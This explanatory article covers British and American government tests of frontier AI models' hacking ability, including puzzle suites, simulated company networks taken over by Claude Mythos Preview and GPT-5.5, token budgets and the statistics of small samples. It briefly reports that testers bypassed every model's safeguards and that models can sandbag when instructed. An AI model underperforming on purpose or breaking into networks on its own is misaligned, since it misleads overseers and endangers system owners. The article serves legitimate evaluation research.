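# Government Cybersecurity Tests of Frontier AI Models and What They Show About Capability

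## What a government breach test is and who runs it

A government breach test is a trial in which a public body instructs an AI model to break into a computer system and records how far it gets. The target is a simulation that the testers control, and in most tests the model works alone throughout. The tests cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or help an intruder get in. Government testing of this kind began in 2023, and most of the published results come from two agencies, one British and one American.

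### The agencies

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs these tests. Founded in 2023, it describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems and includes models released up to October 2025. The report covers hacking, chemistry, biology and the ability of models to copy themselves, among other subjects. AISI can report that a model has a dangerous skill, but it is not a regulator and does not license models.

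Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST documents from that period shorten the name to "US AISI", which is easy to confuse with the British body. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, according to ABC News in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Most of the centre's published assessments carry the older name,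 CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's official remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity among the named risks. The centre also assesses rival countries' systems and the state of international competition, which helps to explain why several of its published assessments concern Chinese models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of all kinds by May 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's funding, according to ABC News' figures.

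When AISI publishes a worrying result, it refers readers to a third body, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for advice on what to do about it. NCSC does not list testing AI models among its jobs. It is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and since 2016 it has advised organisations on defending themselves and helped them when an attack succeeds.

Other governments work on common testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, set up in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A member has not necessarily published a breach test of its own.

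### The parts of a test

A test is run on a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model. Developers save many checkpoints during training and often keep adjusting a model afterwards, so two checkpoints with the same public name can differ in ability. The International Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, warns that even the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers, for instance because one has compressed it or shortened the text it can take in at once. A careful tester therefore records the version, the provider and the settings.

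A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software that connects it to a computer. The scaffold gives the model its goal and a description of its tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. This repeats until the model reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of budget. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, and every breach test score measures the agent as a whole.

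The token budget is the maximum amount of text a model may process in one attempt, measured in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests from the spring of 2026 of a model made by the American company Anthropic. The limit was 2.5 million tokens for easier puzzles, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for simulated networks. A larger budget lets a model try more approaches and recover from more mistakes, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

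The model's task takes one of two main forms. The first is a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle. The designers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model can reach it only by finding and exploiting that weakness. Marking is simple because a program can check whether the string is right. AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a human would need to solve them. The four levels are technical non-expert, apprentice (under a year in the field), practitioner, and expert (typically ten years or more).

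A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion, which takes many skills, than these puzzles, which test one at a time. It is a simulated network of several computers, often divided into segments, where the model has to chain many steps, such as exploring the network, gaining a foothold on one machine, and using what it finds there to reach the next. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Because few models finish a range, testers also measure partial progress by counting the steps completed or the flags captured along the way.

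The last part is the score. A model given the same task twice will not do the same thing each time, so testers run each task several times. AISI has mostly used five or ten attempts on its puzzles and reports the average success rate. Another convention counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which can give a much higher figure. If a model has a chance $p$ of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 30% of the time therefore has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The 83% is the relevant figure if an intruder can retry freely, and the 30% is relevant if the first failed attempt would expose them.

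### Why testers turn safeguards off

Companies release their models with safeguards against misuse. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations to block some outputs, and may ban users who break the rules. These safeguards interfere with a breach test because a model that refuses halfway through a task gets the same score as one that doesn't know how to continue. Testers want to measure the model's ability, so they often test it with some or all of the safeguards disabled. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to the NIST statement that Edwards summarised.

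The score with safeguards disabled is worth knowing even when the safeguards work and nobody outside the company uses that version, because it measures the capability that the safeguards block. Safeguards are a weaker barrier than lack of skill. The AI Security Institute wrote in its trends report that its staff had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested, and that the answers they then got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no protection. Users of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can cheaply remove the trained refusals themselves. A company can also loosen its own rules at any time.

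A test with safeguards off does not show how the public product behaves. The International Network asks testers to state whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. A low score with safeguards on could mean that the model was unable to do the task or that it refused, and somebody has to read the logs to tell which.

### Four claims in one headline

Suppose a newspaper sums up a test as "AI can now take over a company network". A reader could take that in any of these senses:

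- The model took over a simulated network in the test.
- The model could take over a real network.
- A person with the public product could use it to take over a real network.
- Somebody will.

A breach test is direct evidence for the statement at the top. Everything below it needs further evidence, of a different kind each time.

Results from a simulated break-in carry over better to a real network when the two networks are alike. Testers call this external validity. In its report on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that its simulated networks had no human defenders and none of the defensive software that companies often run, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI also gave the model network access and explicitly directed it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems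 on its own once it had network access, but that no one could say for sure how it would do against a well-defended one.

When a person uses the public product, the safeguards are back on and a human is working with the model. Researchers usually study what the model adds through an uplift study, which compares participants who get the AI model with others who have only what they would have had anyway, such as an internet search. AISI has done this in biology, where non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An automated breach test cannot measure uplift in this way because it has no human participants. The method for uplift studies is still being developed, and CAISSI released its first draft of guidance on them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating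 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026, with comments open until February 2027.

The person using the model can make the result better or worse. A novice may not know what to ask for or may not notice when the model has gone wrong. A skilled operator may get the model past the step where it got stuck in the test. So a model that fails a range when working alone could still be very useful to an experienced attacker, and the four statements are not a ranking in which failing to meet a lower one rules out meeting the higher ones.

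Whether somebody will use a model in an attack depends on who wants to attack, what else they could use, how much money and effort the attempt would take, and how well the target has prepared. A test score measures none of these things, and the AI Security Institute states that its trends report is not a forecast. The relevant evidence is the record of actual attacks. Researchers separately study propensity, which is whether a model would attack somebody without being instructed to.

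### Why success and failure weigh differently

A single genuine success shows that a particular model checkpoint, with a particular scaffold and budget, can break into a particular range. However, the model may have seen the puzzle in its training data or found the answer left in the test environment, and testers read the logs partly to catch this. Once they have ruled out such cases, later failures lower the estimate of the model's reliability but don't undo the result.

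A failure is much weaker evidence than a success, partly because a few failed attempts cannot rule out a substantial success rate. A model that succeeds at a task 45% of the time would still fail five attempts out of five about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard, testers who see five failures cannot exclude a true success rate that high. Ten failures out of ten lower that limit only to about 26%.

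A low score may also result from the test setup. AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, changing its instructions and tools but not the model itself. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed with the old scaffold. Testers who used only the old scaffold would have underrated the model and could not have detected the error from the score. Token budget has a similar effect. On the simulated networks, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more.

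A model sometimes fails before it reaches the part of a test that measures the skill in question. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, an AI Security Institute (AISI) range that simulates the kind of system that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls, as AISI noted. Models could in principle also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. AISI has shown that some models can do this on instruction, but at the time of its trends report it had not detected a model doing it unprompted in a test.

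Testers can also inflate a score by repeatedly adjusting a scaffold on the same tasks they will later report, because the scaffold may then fit the quirks of those tasks too closely. To prevent this, the International Network recommends splitting the tasks, typically using 70 to 80% for tuning and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen for the final result.

On balance, the AI Security Institute thinks its tests may generally underestimate the most that models can do. A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when testers have ruled out more of the other explanations. They can do this by putting serious work into the scaffold, allowing many attempts, and checking that the logs contain no refusals and that the score stopped rising well before the tokens ran out.

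## From chat questions to hacking puzzles, 2023 to 2025

The AI Security Institute began testing frontier models in November 2023. Its earliest hacking tests used what it calls chat-based probing, in which a tester asks a model questions and judges the answers. The answers can show what a model knows, but they are a poor guide to what it can do, because a model may describe an attack correctly and then fail to carry it out. Someone also has to grade every reply. By April 2024 the institute was using capture-the-flag tasks, which avoid both problems.

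### The first published scores

In April 2024, the institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) ran the exercise that produced its first published scores, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Tech.eu covered the scores on 20 May in *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

AISI tested five models already in public use and gave them colour names such as Red and Purple, so outsiders cannot match a score to a product. The models attempted 83 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, 12 from a competition for university students, and 10 that experts had written privately for the institute. Each model had three attempts at each puzzle and needed to succeed only once. The most capable models solved more than half of the school puzzles. Of the university puzzles, they solved some that required reverse engineering (working out what a program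 does without its source code) but none of the others.

The scoring rule makes "more than half" sound better than it was. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, a model that succeeded in only 21% of its attempts would have solved more than half of them with three tries at each.

AISI included the private puzzles because the competition puzzles and their solutions might have been in the models' training data. The models did about as well on the private set, which AISI took as a sign that they had not simply memorised answers. That inference is reasonable, but with ten puzzles, each worth ten percentage points, only a large difference would have shown.

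### The joint tests of late 2024

Testing before release, while the developer can still act on the findings, started on a small scale. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the British institute tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US institute, according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Because Anthropic did not say how much access the testers had, the post inferred that it was shallow. It warned that users with more time and better techniques might later draw out abilities that such testers miss.

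An upgraded version of the same model followed in October, and this time both institutes tested it before release. They published their findings on 19 November, the first time they had shared results of parallel testing, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The institutes ran separate tests with different puzzles.

The British half used 47 puzzles, 15 public and 32 private. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report the share of puzzles each model solved at least once in ten attempts. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 puzzles at the technical non-expert level and 36% of the 14 at the apprentice level. The June version solved 82% and 29%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 52% and 0%.

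The American half of the testing used Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the puzzles, compared with 35% for the best older model.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the summary for general readers, lists the apprentice and Cybench scores as its key findings on hacking. The models differ by only one solved puzzle on each test, with five against four on the apprentice puzzles and thirteen against fourteen on Cybench. The summary warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error, and these clearly do.

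Cybench also includes the time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle in the original competition. For 16 of the 40 puzzles, that time was more than 75 minutes, and none of the tested models solved any of those 16 even once in ten attempts. This result is more informative than the overall percentages because it shows roughly how hard a puzzle the models could solve. Solve time is still a rough measure of difficulty, since team sizes and rules differed between competitions.

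The British testers also took three puzzles that Sonnet had failed alone and had a person give it hints or correct its course. This let them see how much help it needed, which automated scoring cannot show. In one puzzle, Sonnet found two of the three weaknesses but could not complete the core of the task, even with further hints. In another, it drew up a correct plan but could not implement it. For these puzzles at least, ideas from a helper did not make up for the model's lack of skill in execution.

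In December the two institutes repeated the exercise with o1, an OpenAI model. It solved 18 Cybench puzzles, or 45%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Three of the puzzles it solved, all in cryptography, were ones no other model had solved. Specialists from two other American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, read the transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the puzzles were.

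In the British tests, o1 had no such lead. It scored 79% at the technical non-expert level, below the upgraded Sonnet's 90%. o1's apprentice-level score is uncertain because the report gives 46% in the summary and 36% in the results section.

The December report also included a retest of Sonnet. Its apprentice score rose from 36% to 46%, with one fewer puzzle in the category, and its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%. Within a month, the score of nominally the same model had changed by more than the November gap between Sonnet and its predecessor. The 2024 tests could show that these models were able to do beginners' work and some apprentice work, but could not reliably rank them against each other.

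### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, September 2025

In its next major publication on hacking, the American centre, by then called CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The White House had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models in a policy document called America's AI Action Plan. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates". The main finding on hacking was that the gap between the American and DeepSeek models was among the widest of any subject. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

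The cybersecurity part used Cybench and CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from publicly catalogued flaws in real software. In December 2025, CAISI republished the scores and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.

| Model | Developer | CVE-Bench (%) | Cybench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | Anthropic | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (open-weight) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
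| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The size of the American lead depended on the model and the benchmark. On Cybench, GPT-5 was more than 33 points ahead of DeepSeek's V3.1, while Opus 4 was only 7 points ahead. On CVE-Bench, the two American models were level with each other and about 30 points ahead of V3.1. A reader who saw only the Cybench results might conclude that one company was far ahead of all the others. DeepSeek's Cybench score more than doubled between R1 and V3.1.

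Press coverage could mislead readers about what CAISI had measured. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* included the Cybench gap, but its headline refers to a separate part of the evaluation, on how easily outsiders can trick the models into following malicious instructions. How easily a model can be tricked this way doesn't show how well it can hack.

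GPT-5's 73.5% success rate on Cybench, up from about 35% for o1 a year earlier, also left much less room to distinguish later models. In 2026 CAISI used another puzzle set, CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

### AISI's task suite and the rise in scores

The British institute had meanwhile built up a larger set of its own puzzles, which it calls narrow cyber tasks. By July 2026 there were 96, covering vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography and other skills. The institute uses 70 of them for comparisons over time, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Of those 70, 18 are at the technical non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert.

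AISI defines an apprentice as someone with roughly one to three years of professional security experience, and a practitioner as someone with three to ten. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts apprentices at under a year in its summary but at one to three years in its glossary.

These levels are based on judgement. US AISI and UK AISI explained that, in the 2024 suite, the person who wrote or adapted a task proposed its rating, and one in-house researcher then adjusted the ratings for consistency. For the public tasks, they could also look at how human competitors had done. The scale ran from 0 to 6, but the suite had no tasks at the top two levels, which were reserved for the skills of nation states. The institutes also cautioned that a task rated at a given level may not resemble the work of a person at that level. Passing half the apprentice tasks therefore does not show that a model could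 do half of an apprentice's job.

With those reservations, the rise is large. The AI Security Institute published its first public analysis of the trend in December 2025. Models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023 and just over 10% in early 2024. By the time of the report, the best models averaged 50%. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, and it later specified that no model had done so before April of that year. It estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, a figure it later cut to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

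The 2025 charts plot the best score reached so far, so the line can only rise or stay flat. That is the right choice for readers who want to know what the strongest available model can do. But the charts show little about the typical model, and a lucky score stays on the chart until a better one replaces it. The report also omits the names of models and companies, so outsiders cannot check a point on the chart against other tests of the same model.

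### Comparing old scores with new ones

The published success rates are not directly comparable across tests. They were more than half of the school puzzles in May 2024, 36% of apprentice puzzles in November 2024, and 50% of apprentice tasks in December 2025. The May 2024 figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, the November 2024 figure allows ten attempts, and the December 2025 figure is an average over single attempts. The puzzles changed as well. In November 2024 most of the British suite was at the technical non-expert level, whereas more than a third of the later 70-task subset is practitioner or expert work.

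The institute's own charts avoid most of these problems, but not all. The notes to the charts that the AI Security Institute published in April 2026 give the conditions for each group of models:

- On technical non-expert and apprentice tasks, models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus had 10 runs per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens each.
- On the same tasks, models from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview had 5 runs, with the same token limit.
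- On practitioner and expert tasks, a separate chart covers only models since August 2025, which had 5 runs with up to 50 million tokens.

The change from 10 runs to 5 matters little, because it makes scores noisier but doesn't raise or lower them on average. The token budget matters more, because it grew twentyfold on the hard tasks and scores there partly reflect the increase. Mythos Preview's 73% on expert tasks was measured at 50 million tokens, so comparing it with an older model's score at 2.5 million mixes the effect of the larger budget with the difference between the models.

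The joint tests offer some evidence on whether the older models would have solved expert tasks with more tokens, although they used a different set of puzzles. When the American testers cut the limit on Cybench from 100 messages to 50, Sonnet's success rate fell by less than one point, according to US AISI and UK AISI, so more messages would probably have helped it little. A month later, US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 was still solving new puzzles at the point where the other models had levelled off. The budget therefore probably matters little for the scores of 2023 and most of 2024, but matters increasingly from o1 onwards.

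On its charts, the AI Security Institute places each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later checkpoint. If the later checkpoints were better, the charts overstate early capability and make the rise look slower than it was.

Comparisons between models seem to depend less on the test setup than the scores themselves do. In July 2026, AISI matched open-weight models with closed models of similar ability on the 70 tasks, at 2.5 million tokens. It got the same matches with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

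### What eight expert tasks can support

The expert level matters most to anyone worried about serious attacks, and in the 70-task subset it has the fewest tasks. In the trends report AISI calculates its error bars from the success rate on each task, using the standard error of the mean:

$$\text{SEM} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and $n$ is the number of tasks. If a model always solves about half of the tasks at a level and never solves the others, $s$ is about 0.5. The standard error is then about 10 percentage points for the 25 apprentice tasks and about 18 for the 8 expert tasks. A 95% range for the expert tasks, roughly two standard errors either way, would run from about 15% to 85%.

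More attempts at the same eight puzzles would not reduce the uncertainty much, because it comes from the choice of puzzles. A different eight that the same reviewers judged equally hard might have suited the model better or worse. The eight puzzles are also spread over several skills, with only one or two for each, which is too few to show that a model is an expert in cryptography, for example, but not in web exploitation.

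A set of eight tasks can show that a model has solved a task no model had solved before, provided it did not copy the answer from the internet. It can also show a very large change, such as a rise from solving none of the tasks to solving most of them. It is too small to show that a model scoring 60% is better than one scoring 50%, or to give a dependable estimate of how often a model would succeed at expert work in general.

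The shortage of expert-level tasks was worse in December 2024, when the British suite had only two, according to US AISI and UK AISI. A score of zero on two tasks was weak evidence that models lacked expert skill, although their trouble with apprentice tasks also suggested this.

### What a puzzle leaves out

Even a hundred expert puzzles would share certain limits. Puzzles isolate skills to some degree, although some in the joint tests took several steps. They are also usually short enough that the model doesn't have to follow a plan for long or choose which of many machines to focus on.

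Puzzle designers also make sure that there is an exploitable weakness, so it helps to keep trying. An intruder on a real system may spend days on a program that has no usable flaw. The puzzle's flag is unmistakable, so it is clear when the model has finished, whereas an intruder often has to judge whether what they have found is worth anything.

Hacking puzzles also have no defenders working against the model, so it can solve them without trying to avoid detection. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of puzzles, along with lack of realism and limited complexity. In the joint tests of 2024, the British testers did not assess social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, or knowledge of the systems that run critical infrastructure.

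All of this suggests that puzzle scores overstate the models' ability, but some features of the tests have the opposite effect. AISI's default instructions gave the model as little information as possible, to keep the tasks difficult, and the model had no human help in the automated runs. In 2024 both institutes spent far less on each attempt than hiring a person for the same work would have cost. An attacker with a larger budget and some knowledge of the target might get more out of the same model. The puzzle results alone cannot show which effect is larger.

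The main advantage of hacking puzzles is that they are easy to run and mark. Their lack of realism did not matter much while models were failing apprentice-level tasks, because a model that cannot solve a self-contained problem is unlikely to manage a chain of them. The lack of realism began to matter in 2025, when the best models were solving half of the apprentice tasks and a few of the expert ones.

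By then the AI Security Institute (AISI) was also running models through a cyber range. It reported results for the first three of nine flags in one simulated network. Each flag took a sequence of actions to reach. Models were increasingly able to reach the easiest of the three, but success on the other two remained low, even though AISI scored each flag separately rather than requiring all three in one run.

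## The first simulated company network taken over by a model, spring 2026

In March 2026, AISI published tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, or simulated networks, that it had built. No model finished either. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over one of the networks from start to finish, and in May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had finished both.

### The two ranges

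The Last Ones simulates a company's office network with about 20 hosts (computers and servers) spread over four subnets, which are separate sections of the network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Its 32 steps run from initial exploration to full control. The institute roughly estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's tests and risks, describes what is evidently the same simulated network and puts the expert's time at "over 10 hours".

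Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It also simulates ordinary office computers, as The Last Ones does. The designers decide how much counts as one step, so Cooling Tower's seven steps are not necessarily less work than the 32 in The Last Ones, and a model that completes 16 of those 32 has not necessarily done half the work.

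In both ranges the attacker starts with access to the network, which security testers call assumed compromise. This means the model doesn't have to get in from outside, for instance by tricking an employee. Once inside, it has to find and use a chain of weaknesses that the designers put there. According to Anthropic, real companies often have these kinds of weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials.

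### The result of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they would use it to find and fix flaws in important software before models of similar ability became widely available. The British institute had tested the model before its release.

The AI Security Institute measured Mythos Preview's success rate at 73% on expert-level puzzles. The rate on practitioner puzzles was about 93%, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so the puzzles left little room to measure further improvement. The Last Ones, a simulated company network, left more room. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

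Mythos Preview's ten attempts averaged 22 steps, but the results varied widely. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. (The published average is rounded, so the true figure for those seven could be anything from 17 to a little over 18.) When Mythos Preview failed, then, it got only about two steps further than Opus 4.6 usually did.

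That comparison favors Opus 4.6, because it drops Mythos Preview's three best runs and keeps all ten of Opus 4.6's. But it shows that most of the six-step lead came from the three successful runs. If they had also ended at step 18, the lead would have been about two steps. Perhaps some obstacle in the second half of the range stopped most runs, and a run that got past it could usually finish. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, since the seven failed runs may have ended at very different points.

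It is also hard to tell why a run stops where it does. In July, AISI noted that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan coherent. For this reason, and because it has only a few ranges, AISI treats comparisons between models on ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its much larger set of puzzles.

### Why the failure on Cooling Tower said little

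Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the test did not show what it could do with industrial controls.

Anthropic wrote that the failure on Cooling Tower put a bound on how much the model had improved. The AI Security Institute said only that the result did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking operational technology. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts a few weeks later, which justified the institute's caution.

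To finish, the newer checkpoint also had to get through the industrial part, so it has at least as much skill with industrial controls as this range demands. Its success doesn't show that the earlier checkpoint had the same skill but never got to use it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, every other model had failed all ten of its attempts at Cooling Tower. The institute had not published the average number of steps, so Epoch AI could not use the new result in its calculations, and outsiders don't know how far the seven unsuccessful attempts got.

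### GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint

On 30 April the institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, but did better on a range of puzzles, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need another 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, but on these figures OpenAI needed about three weeks.

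AISI's May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave updated figures. It listed 3 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 instead of 2, without explaining the change, and 6 in 10 for the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview had two checkpoints, which caused much of the confusion about how far ahead it was. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger one that Project Glasswing's participants received on 7 April. Anthropic likewise says in the system card that the outside testers had an early snapshot. Epoch AI treats the checkpoint with 6 completions as the stronger version. If that is right, the score of 3 in 10 reported in the news in April understated the capability of the model that Anthropic's partners were already using, and GPT-5.5 had caught up with an outdated version.

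### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed in the long run. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. If a model succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ attempts, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

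with $z = 1.96$. The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, works badly for small samples. It would say that a model with no successes in ten attempts has a true rate of exactly zero.

| Model | Range | Completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
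| GPT-5.5, as reported in April | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-5.5, as reported in May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for 3 and 6 completions overlap from 31% to 60%, so both results are compatible with the same true rate. But two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the results directly. Together, the two checkpoints had nine completions in 20 attempts. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split those nine six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% requires about 42 attempts with each checkpoint.

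The doubling from 3 to 6 could easily be luck based on The Last Ones alone, but other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, and Epoch AI found a marked difference between the two versions on other benchmarks. No such evidence supports ranking GPT-5.5 above or below the earlier checkpoint because of one run.

Even the difference between Mythos Preview's 3 completions and Opus 4.6's none could be due to chance. If the models were equally good, all three completions would go to the same model about 21% of the time. The step counts are better evidence because they include every run, not only those that reached the end.

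Ten attempts are enough to establish that a complete takeover of this network is possible and not extremely rare. Even if the earlier checkpoint's true rate were only 11%, the bottom of its interval, it would have about a 69% chance of at least one takeover in ten tries. If nobody is monitoring the network, an attacker loses only time and money on a failed attempt, so the exact rate affects how much time and money an attack takes more than whether it eventually works.

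### Why the token budget mattered

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Many of the institute's earlier runs had stopped at 10 million, and with that limit it would have recorded no takeover in the spring of 2026.

A large token budget only helps a model that can use it. A budget of 100 million tokens is far more than any model can read at once, so on a long attempt the model has to work from a shortened record of what it has already done. Older models tended to lose track or fail to recover from mistakes, and their scores soon stopped rising as the budget grew.

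The institute and Irregular, a security company, studied this change in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. They tested models from before and during November 2025 on some of their private puzzles, with tools to condense the record of each attempt. The newer models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was usual in the field. About 8% of the institute's puzzles were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

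On these puzzles the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If $T$ is the number of tokens per attempt, then

$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b\log_2 T$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each worth a little over 5 points. Going from 2 to 4 million takes 2 million extra tokens, while going from 50 to 100 million takes 50 million extra for the same gain. The relation is approximate and cannot hold forever, since no success rate can exceed 100%. The institute also cautions that its samples were too small to fix the true rates precisely.

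Models also completed more steps on the ranges as their token budgets grew. If a score is still rising at the budget limit, as Mythos Preview's was, the AISI analysis treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do. The analysis also found that tasks that take a skilled human longer require more tokens, so a fixed budget is much more likely to cut short a range that takes an expert 20 hours than a puzzle that takes one hour.

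Unequal budgets make comparisons with older models less certain. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, according to notes the AI Security Institute published with its results. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex had only five runs at that limit, and GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 had none above 10 million tokens. Epoch AI thinks the lower limit probably made no difference to GPT-4o, whose performance had levelled off far below that.

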